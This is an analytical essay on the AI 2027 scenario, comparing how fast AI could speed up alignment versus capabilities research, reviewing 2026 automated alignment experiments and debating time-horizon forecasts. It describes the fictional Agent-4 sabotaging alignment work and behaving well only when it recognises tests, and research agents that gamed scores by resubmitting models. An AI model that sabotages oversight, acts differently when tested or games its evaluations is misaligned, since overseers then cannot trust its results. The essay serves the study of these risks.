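The worked example shows why switching to a weaker model slows alignment research so little. If humans do 20% of the work, an AI that does the rest 70 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 4.7x, and one that does it 20 times as fast gives 4.2x. The switch reduces OpenBrain's speed by more than two thirds in capabilities research but only about an eighth in alignment research.

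The extra people matter more. Suppose five times as many researchers get through the human part five times as fast. That part then takes 4% of the original time instead of 20%, and the AI's part takes another 4% (80% divided by 20), so the overall speedup is 12.5x. If readable reasoning also let each researcher reach a judgement in half the time, the speedup would be about 17x, close to Safer-1's 20x for capabilities. Real teams would gain less, because five people rarely reach a sound judgement five times as fast as one. But the calculation shows how the ending can close most of the gap without a more capable AI.

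AI 2027 gives no multiplier for alignment research in this period, but one of its appendices implies a high one. AIs do most of the thinking and all the coding, while people read the reports, examine the arguments for safety and debate what to do. Without AI, the same work would have taken hundreds of top researchers "many years". If that means five to ten years, and OpenBrain does the work in the three months from October to January, alignment research is 20 to 40 times as fast.

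That is at least as fast as Safer-1 makes capabilities research. With an AI that does its own part 20 times as fast, alignment research could reach even 20x only if human judgement took almost no time. "Many years" is too vague to settle the matter, and OpenBrain doesn't rely on Safer-1 alone. In a footnote, the company enlists the help of Agent-4, the AI it trusts least, to train Safer-1, because people would have little chance of keeping up without it. Still, the ending seems to need human judgement to go from the main limit on alignment research to a minor one within weeks.

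The limit returns in a different form with Safer-3, which uses a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. People can't fully follow its reasoning, but Safer-2 can, so OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to check it and plans to have each model check the next. By April 2028 almost a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed on Safer-4, which is superintelligent. The AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some of the alignment team ask for more time, but OpenBrain continues because its Chinese rival is close behind.

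In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending, in the same month as the takeoff forecast's median date. The slowdown gives people time to find one AI they have good reason to trust. After that they have to rely on AI judgement, as they did with Agent-3, but they have better evidence that they can trust it.

### Is the good ending too easy?

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge making "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" in the slowdown ending. They describe this ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, hard work and the right people winning power struggles. They wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible, then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't recommend the rest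 of what OpenBrain does.

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write an ending that would work even if a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause needed implausible assumptions about international politics. This weakens the slowdown ending as evidence about how long alignment research takes. The work takes about three months partly because OpenBrain, with a competitor two months behind, can't take any longer. Even then the company has no time to test its improvements properly, and Lifland said the people in the story can't be very confident that they have succeeded.

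The reliance on readable reasoning is another weak point. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that avoiding training AIs' reasoning to look good won't be enough once the AIs are superhuman at AI research. They assume that researchers will have developed or at least explored stronger techniques by 2027. OpenBrain's search for a training method is also risky. If the company keeps changing the method until the model's reasoning looks right, it may find one that produces good-looking reasoning instead of good goals. Choosing between methods this way puts the same kind of pressure on the reasoning as training on it directly, though less of it.

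In the story, the Chinese company DeepCent is an example of how this could go wrong. It also suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for an alignment strategy that is quick and reduces performance only slightly. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. DeepCent picks a strategy that everyone present believes in, and it fails without their noticing. OpenBrain has more expertise and a model whose reasoning it can read, so it is more likely to succeed. But in both countries, people end up trusting a superhuman AI based on tests they can't fully check.

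### Is the rest of the story too pessimistic?

Alignment research might also go faster than it does in the scenario before October 2027. One reason is that OpenBrain chooses to have only ten alignment researchers. In the slowdown ending, it vets and brings in several dozen more almost immediately, so it could have done this in January. It would then have had five times as much human judgement available when Agent-3 arrived.

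Kokotajlo and colleagues base the small team on the companies of 2025, each of which they estimate had between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman AI. They say the leading company could easily make much more or much less effort than OpenBrain does.

The AIs might also be easier to understand. As of April 2025, no leading company was known to have put neuralese into its best models. AI 2027 guesses that the gains weren't yet worth the loss of training efficiency, and forecasts that this would change by April 2027. But it also considers it possible that the first AIs to automate AI research will still reason mostly in English that reflects what they are really doing. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and AI 2027 says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". OpenBrain would have something like Safer-1 from the start and wouldn't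 have to give up its lead to build it.

Finally, the team may not need to judge everything that Agent-3 produces. Agent-3 isn't plotting against the company, so much of its alignment research could be sound. Researchers could try its proposals on deliberately misaligned models and concentrate on the few that work. Humans would then do a smaller share of the work, though someone would still have to decide whether the test models were enough like the real one. In the story they aren't, and Agent-4 recognises the tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it behaves well during them.

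The story may be too pessimistic, or its good ending too easy, depending largely on how much of alignment research requires human judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to assume that this share is large until October 2027 and falls steeply once people can read a model's reasoning. Readable reasoning would help, but the story doesn't show that it would help as much or as quickly as the good ending requires.

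### Lifland's view in 2026

AI 2027 has no alignment counterpart to its takeoff forecast. When Filan raised this on AXRP, Lifland said the group might have something like one for its next scenario. He considers alignment one of the hardest parts of the future to predict. For AI 2027, the team went through the story at a whiteboard and decided what each model's goals would be at each point and why. He said the AIs in the story turn out misaligned mostly because this was the team's median view when they started. He said he was "generally confused" about how likely alignment is to go well. He also isn't confident that a real company would use OpenBrain's particular techniques, and sees them as examples of what could plausibly happen.

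Lifland has since worked on a very simple model of alignment. In this model, the chance of success depends on two things:

- how much computing power a company spends on alignment, relative to what it would spend if it went at full speed on capabilities
- how well the company's leaders and the leaders of its alignment team make decisions

He has also considered a more detailed version that would run in time steps, as the takeoff simulation does. At each step it would track the AI's goals, the test results and people's beliefs about those goals. People could then respond, for instance by training out bad behaviour they had caught or switching to a safer but slower kind of AI.

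Lifland doubts that such a simulation would be useful yet. It would need a good estimate of how likely a given training process is to produce misaligned goals, and of how much each response would change that likelihood. Without one, the rest of the model would only add detail to a guess. He thinks the most promising approach is to take a specific training process, list the goals it could plausibly produce, and work out how strongly researchers can select between them.

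In his simple model, alignment depends on resources and good decisions, and research speed isn't included. The model could represent OpenBrain increasing the share of its computing power used for alignment training from 1% to 40%, but it couldn't show whether ten researchers with 200,000 AI assistants make progress twice as fast as they would alone, or 20 times as fast.

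## Is there good reason to expect AI to speed up alignment research less?

There is good reason to expect a smaller speedup for the parts of alignment research where nobody can measure whether a result is right. The case is much weaker for problems where researchers can test solutions with quick experiments, and AI agents have already made progress on some of those. But even an equal speedup would be too small if alignment research has further to go than capabilities research.

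### How large does the speedup need to be?

Suppose that people without AI would need C more years to develop a dangerous AI and A more years to learn how to align it. If AI makes capabilities research s_c times as fast and alignment research s_a times as fast, they take C/s_c and A/s_a years. Alignment is ready first only if A/s_a is less than C/s_c, which is the same as:

s_a / s_c > A / C

For example, suppose alignment needs 15 years of work and dangerous capability needs 10. For alignment to be ready first, AI has to speed it up more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capabilities. If AI makes both go 10 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after 12 months and alignment is ready after 18, which shrinks the lag from five years to six months.

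A smaller speedup can also make alignment late when it would otherwise have been ready in time. If alignment needed only 8 years of work, it would be ready two years early without AI. With a 5x speedup for alignment and 10x for capabilities, it would be ready after 19 months, seven months too late. With the previous section's illustrative speedups of 4.6x and 50x, alignment would be ready in time only if it needed less than a tenth as much work as dangerous capability.

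When the speedups change over time, the relevant measure is the total progress each kind of research has made. If capabilities research reached a 10x speedup two years before AI sped up alignment research at all, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress in that time while alignment research made two.

Nobody knows A or C. The condition also treats alignment as a problem to be solved once, although alignment methods would have to keep working as AI became more capable. It still shows that AI also helping alignment research isn't enough to make a fast takeoff safe.

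### Why alignment research might gain less

Alignment researchers get weaker feedback than capabilities researchers, as in AI 2027's story. They want to know whether a model will do something harmful once it has the chance, but they can't safely test this by giving a powerful model that chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the model.

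Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that deciding what this evidence means is a "fuzzy" task, with no clear criteria for success. They expect such tasks to be more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some of them, so training an AI on human approval would teach it the same mistakes.

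This could make alignment research look faster than it is. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce errors that reviewers miss, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The speedup in the condition above should count only correct results, so it could be well below the rate at which agents write convincing papers.

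Combining many results into one judgement about safety is also hard. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing that a model is misaligned. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption that makes them all fail, that chance rises to about 10%. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions, so having them run more studies may add less evidence than it seems to.

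Alignment research may also depend more on new ideas. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work into four kinds and expects AI to help with them at very different times:

- Carrying out a specified task, such as running a known test on a new model. In March 2026 he expected nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months.
- Open-ended technical work, such as designing a test for a particular behaviour. He saw rapid progress here and no sign of a wall, though he expected theory to lag behind experiments.
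- Turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deception exactly enough to test for it. He expected a speedup of about 2x and no sudden improvement within 18 months.
- Deciding which research directions matter, which he expected AI to automate last.

Africa thinks most of the research programmes he has in mind are held up by the third kind of work. If that work made up 20% of alignment research and AI doubled its speed, while making the other 80% go 50 times as fast, the overall speedup would be about 8.6x. That is nearly double the 4.6x in the previous section's example, where AI didn't help with the human part, but far below 50x. The 2x figure is a personal estimate, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence for this kind of work thin.

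Companies also have stronger incentives to automate capabilities research, since it leads more directly to better products. Automating any job takes effort, including building tools, collecting examples and paying experts to judge results. Alignment is a young field with relatively few examples and experts, so without a deliberate effort, companies would probably automate it later.

Finally, an AI with goals of its own might sabotage alignment research, as Agent-4 does in the story. It would have much less reason to sabotage capabilities research. Sabotage would be a serious problem, but the case for a smaller speedup doesn't depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the agents aren't plotting.

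### A forecast for ten research areas

One forecaster combined these considerations into a score for each of ten areas of AI research, to predict the order in which AI would make them progress ten times as fast as today, but not the dates. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, asked three AI models for their own ratings, and averaged the two sets, giving more weight to the human ratings. A higher score means an area should be easier to speed up.

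| Alignment and safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 |
| AI control (safeguards against an AI that resists them) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work they can't easily check) | 4.76 | Later training, after a model has learned from general text | 6.21 |
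| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for the initial training on general text | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The two groups' scores overlap. Three of the safety areas score higher than algorithms for initial training, which need a lot of computing power to test. Alignment theory scores lowest because it depends on new insights and offers almost no way to check progress.

The averages differ by 1.24 points. In a recalculation from the published ratings and weights, better feedback favours capabilities research by 1.18 points and needing less computing power favours safety research by 1.05, so these two nearly cancel. Most of the remaining difference comes from reliance on new ideas (0.38), the risk of sabotage (0.34) and company incentives (0.30).

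Removing sabotage still leaves capabilities research ahead by 0.94 points. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to make the averages equal. The conclusion holds up fairly well if the weights change, but it depends on ratings that are mostly judgement.

The forecaster spent about a week on the project and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The method doesn't account for how well the work divides among many agents, where people would slow it down, or whether researchers would move between areas. The scores suggest which areas might reach a 10x speedup first, but they don't measure speedup, so a difference of 1.24 points could mean a delay of a month or several years.

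One commenter thought the forecaster had missed an advantage for alignment by treating task length as roughly neutral. As AIs take on longer tasks, capabilities researchers will need longer tests to tell whether a new model is better. Testing an AI that does well on week-long tasks will take weeks, unless someone first develops a quick substitute. Much alignment research could continue with tasks lasting minutes or hours.

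### Which alignment research can people check?

Feedback has more weight in the forecast than most other factors, so it matters how much alignment research lacks feedback. In an April 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary experimental science has no single number to improve, but people can test its theories with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can mostly only evaluate an answer by thinking and arguing about it.

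Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces deception, or whether an interpretation of a model's internal workings predicts its behaviour. Physicists and biologists have a good record of settling questions like these, so he is fairly optimistic about automating this work. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, such as deciding which threats to prepare for or whether the overall argument for a model's safety is sound, because people often disagree about such questions for decades.

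Evaluation problems affect capabilities research too. Companies want AIs that can design products, plan a business and do original science, and none of these has a simple score. Capabilities researchers also have to interpret experiments and choose between vague plans. If AI can't do this work reliably, capabilities research will slow down. If companies solve the problem for commercial reasons, alignment research may benefit from the same methods.

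People can also judge research by how someone produced it. A scientist trusts a colleague's paper partly because the colleague has been careful and honest before. People have less of this evidence about an AI, so they must check its results more closely. Carlsmith hopes to get more such evidence by studying how AIs behave in new situations and by examining their internal workings.

He therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first. AIs could run many experiments on interpretability, detecting sabotage, and ways for people to judge difficult work. Researchers could then use the best methods to check conceptual research. The plan requires an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

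Sabotage makes this plan harder but doesn't rule it out. Carlsmith thought the models of early 2025 were quite unlikely to be secretly plotting, and that the first AIs able to do this research plausibly wouldn't be either. Companies could also give research tasks to AIs with only short-term goals, or use untrusted AIs only where people can check the work very thoroughly. He calls the last option frightening and would prefer to slow down.

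### Where alignment research has an advantage

Some alignment research needs much less computing power than capabilities research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers working 30 times as fast would speed up capabilities research only about sevenfold, because the chips would be no faster. Alignment theory needs hardly any chips, so equally fast researchers could speed it up nearly 30 times, if they did it well and people could trust the results. Researchers can also run many alignment experiments on small models.

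This advantage may not last. If the initial training of large models produced hidden goals, researchers might have to repeat that training many times to learn how to prevent them. Carlsmith notes that such experiments could quickly become very expensive.

Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave may take thousands of attempts, but anyone can run the prompt and see whether it works. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof. For work like this, people don't need to trust the AI or understand how it found the answer. AI can also help where researchers need quantity. Those who build monitors for AI agents, for example, need many examples of attempted sabotage, and unimpressive ones can still help.

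Companies can also redirect effort to alignment. In the example with 15 years of alignment work, 10 years of capabilities work and equal speedups of 10x, the company could pause capabilities research when it got close to dangerous AI. The alignment work would be finished six months later, or sooner if the company gave it more people and chips.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much work such a pause might allow. In it, a company trains a language model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, then runs copies of it on the same chips to do alignment research. Each month of the company's lead over its competitors would allow as much work as 15,000 people could do in 15 months. This estimate depends on a more or less invented figure for how much text the model must produce to match one second of a researcher's work, and it would be far too high if people had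 to check everything.

Getting companies to pause is the harder problem. A company that moved its AIs to alignment research would give up capabilities progress that speeds up later progress, so a competitor that didn't could overtake it. Most of the leading companies would have to redirect their effort, and the small size of their alignment teams so far gives little reason to expect this without pressure.

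### What AI agents achieved in 2026

In several 2026 experiments, AI agents worked on alignment problems with a clear score. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains language models, with minimal human help, to reduce safety failures. It reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

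In April, Anthropic gave a more open problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. They had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people might have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. Scores ran from 0%, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 100%, if it reached its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The Claude agents reached 97% after five more days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

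Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But The Decoder reported that the result didn't carry over to a production model. The agents had found a way to raise the score in their test setting, which doesn't mean a company can use it.

A larger experiment followed in August, when Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who later gave it the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The experiment covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting flawed goals and concealing uncertainty.

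For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The rules forbade training on the benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

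A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect performance it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores across benchmarks in a way that gave a method zero overall if at least one benchmark showed no improvement.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations to provoke misbehaviour in another. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to exploit the benchmarks.

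### How well did the agents compare with people?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods for each failure. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it. The agents' best score is also likely to be too high, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. In the same summary, the agents' best method is only 20% ahead of the best human one.

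The experiment doesn't give a speedup to use in the condition above. Measuring one would require giving people the same chips and the chance to keep improving their methods. Five agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, almost as long as the eight hours a person had to write one. The agents were much cheaper, though. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour per agent, they cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, while a human proposal cost up to $1,200.

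Human guidance didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is evidence that humans aren't a bottleneck in choosing methods, at least when the goal is already clear.

It is weaker evidence that AI can supply the new ideas alignment research needs. Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones, and 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored higher on novelty than the human ideas. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

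The improvements may also have weakened the models' other abilities. The appendix by Chen and colleagues shows that the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost abilities often couldn't detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so these methods passed. Anthropic's summary is too strong in saying that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities.

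A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning, which later models may not do.

A further test came closer to the situation in AI 2027, where each AI helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures, and the two models were close in ability. The result therefore provides little evidence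 about aligning a much more capable successor.

### What about problems without a score?

In these experiments, people had already done much of the work that alignment researchers find hard. They had identified the failures, decided what counted as improvement, and built and checked the tests. Before accepting each benchmark in the August study, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. The agents could find a fix once they had several good tests, but Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark didn't produce a method that worked more widely.

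Real failures can go unnoticed without the right test. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. AI agents could now help reduce that failure, but only because the company had already discovered it.

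Some failures will also be slow to test even after people know about them. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training. More serious failures might appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days. If so, alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, the opposite of what the commenter on the ten-area forecast expected. The outcome depends on whether short experiments can predict how a model behaves over long periods.

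Progress on measurable problems could still help with those that are harder to measure, as Carlsmith hopes. Agents that are good at experiments could test thousands of ways to help people judge difficult research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Training an AI on easy-to-check tasks helps only if its skill carries over to hard-to-check ones, and people can't confirm that it does unless they can judge those tasks. Breaking a hard question into easier parts leaves some parts that still need judgement, and someone has to combine the answers correctly.

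They suggest testing this on questions that experts can judge but other people can't. Researchers would give non-experts various kinds of AI help and see how often they reached the experts' answers. The tests could also use finished research projects too recent for the AI to know about. Good results would support Carlsmith's plan and suggest that human judgement needn't hold alignment research back as much as it does in AI 2027. The results would be less informative about superhuman research, for which no expert could supply the right answer.

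## Is it reasonable to assume that AI task length grows faster than exponentially?

It is reasonable to expect AI task length to grow faster than exponentially at some point, but there is little evidence for the particular curve in AI 2027 or for starting it in 2025. The curve matters because it brings forward the superhuman coder and therefore the start of takeoff. The AI Futures Project's timelines forecast, by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch forecasters, gives faster-than-exponential growth a probability of 40–45%. Critics found mistakes in the forecast, and correcting them moved one of Lifland's median dates from August 2027 to November 2029.

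Alignment research would go at roughly its ordinary speed during those 27 months, because AI wouldn't have automated coding yet. With the illustrative 4.6x speedup used earlier, the same work would take about six months of takeoff. If the superhuman coder arrives later, more capabilities work remains, so alignment research needs a smaller relative speedup to be ready in time.

### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

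Both of the forecast's methods use an AI's time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI is expected to succeed at a given rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

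The simpler method extends this trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, to estimate when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon is 1.5 months of working time, while Lifland's is 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thinks real coding work at an AI company needs a horizon of about six months, measured against the best people with strong incentives, but that this corresponds to a much longer horizon on METR's scale. The forecast then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than the public ones METR tests.

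The other method, which Lifland prefers, starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI will score about as well as the best human would with eight hours per task. They then estimate how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI needs to handle real work.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
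|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

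The time-horizon trend determines only the top row, which is less than half of Lifland's total and about a sixth of FutureSearch's. The forecasters disagree most about working without feedback. In RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. FutureSearch expected AIs to have largely stopped relying on such frequent feedback by the time they could do long projects in large codebases, but doubted that they would soon plan as well as people when feedback was hard to get. Lifland expected most of the necessary skill to come from learning to do long projects, but admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly affected real work less than he expected.

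For the growth of the time horizon itself, before counting any help from AI, the forecast considers three possibilities:

- Exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Lifland gives this 45% and Jurkovic 50%.
- Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gives this 45% and Jurkovic 40%.
- Subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time. Both give this 10%.

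AI 2027 estimates that task length was doubling every 4.5 months in March 2025, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This is a compromise between METR's seven months for the whole period since 2019 and about 3.5 months for the few models released since 2024.

### What shrinking the doubling time does

If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for n doublings is:

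T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total time approaches 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore finish in a finite time, and the time horizon becomes infinite, which never happens under exponential growth. With a T of 4.5 months, it becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

The table shows how long each kind of growth takes to reach various horizons from 15 minutes, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

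| Time horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 months | 8.6 months |
| 1 working week | 7.3 | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 working month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 working year | 13 | 58 months | 34 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

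The exponential and superexponential curves are almost the same at first, then separate quickly. If a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of a thousand years instead of one, it arrives only about seven months later under superexponential growth, but nearly four years later under exponential growth.

The dates also depend heavily on the length of the first doubling and how much shorter each later doubling is. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months instead of 45. If only the reduction changes, from 10% per doubling to 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15% it does so after 30. The original forecast included uncertainty about the first doubling but fixed the reduction at 10%.

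### How AI's help compounds the effect

In the forecast, AI also speeds up AI research before it fully automates coding. This speedup applies even in the "exponential" case, so the time horizon there grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

Lifland's progress multiplier starts at about 1.1x and reaches 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrives, well above the takeoff forecast's 5x. Jurkovic's reaches 5.5x at that point, which is close to the forecast. Because the multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, 8.5x makes overall progress about 4.8 times as fast.

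Lifland intended the extra speed, meaning the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially. If p is the share of the required progress already made, his formula was:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × 75^p

The intended formula gives a multiplier of 1.1x at the start, 1.87x halfway and 8.5x at the end. But the published code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, so it reached 3.06x halfway. The intended formula cuts the time to a superhuman coder to about 65% of what it would be without AI help, while the code cut it to about 52%.

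The next table applies both versions to Lifland's median estimates, including the four months for speed and cost. It leaves out the gap between internal and public models, and a slowdown in compute growth that the forecast assumes from 2029.

| Time to a superhuman coder | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 77 months | 41 months |
| With the intended speedups | 50 months | 27 months |
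| With the speedups in the published code | 40 months | 21 months |

Superexponential growth removes nearly half of the 77 months, and AI help removes about a third of what remains. Together they move the superhuman coder's arrival from August 2031 to about June 2027, only three months later than in AI 2027's story.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast, mostly about how it extends the trend. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) answered the main points in detail in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

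titotal's main objection was that the superexponential curve had almost no support. The forecasters had cited METR's faster trend since 2024, which could have been a temporary burst or a new but steady pace. They had also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it is, and the forecasters withdrew this argument. They had also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

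Lifland and colleagues agreed that their thinking had been "underdeveloped" and that the recent speedup was weak evidence. But they now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, for two reasons.

One reason to assume so is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon. If an AI can do everything human experts can at least 80% of the time, no task is too long for it. To get from 15 minutes to infinity in a finite time, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a problem that no person could solve doesn't count. This answers the objection that an infinite horizon is absurd because there will always be problems too hard for any AI.

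Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times as fast. In the time allowed for a task, they could make 100 attempts. Even if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. The argument works only if the attempts are independent and the coders can recognise a correct answer, which can be hard on the vague, years-long projects at issue.

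The other reason is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning, breaking a project into parts, and noticing and recovering from mistakes. A one-minute task depends more on specialised knowledge. An AI that gets better at these general skills should improve at many long tasks at once, so later doublings should be easier.

These are good reasons to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but they don't show that it was already bending at task lengths of 15 minutes. Lifland intuitively expects substantial acceleration to begin between tasks of a few weeks and a few months. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without first checking what his answers implied, he judged each doubling to be about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years.

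Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 7% less time than the one before until the horizon reaches one working month, and 30% less after that. The horizon then reaches 10 years in about 39 months, close to the forecast's 37. If growth is instead exponential up to one month and doublings shorten by the same 30% afterwards, it takes 56 months. Most of acceleration's effect on the date therefore comes from the shorter task lengths, where the arguments for it are weakest.

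titotal also objected that the starting horizon barely affects the result. The horizon becomes infinite after 10T whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Lifland and colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because each doubling's difficulty depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good answer. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes, so on the same curve the first of them would take 16 years and all of them together about 160 years. But it makes the estimate of the current doubling time even more important, since that estimate now determines how far along the curve AI is.

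Next, titotal extended the assumed speedups to past years. The code implied that AI research had gone 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. For earlier years, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. Lifland traced this to the mistake in the code described above. Correcting it moved his median forecast for the superhuman coder nine months later.

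After the correction, the superexponential curve also fit METR's past data much better, while the exponential curve fit the earliest models worse. Lifland and colleagues say they were lucky, because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing. They also put little weight on the earliest models, which METR measured with a different kind of task.

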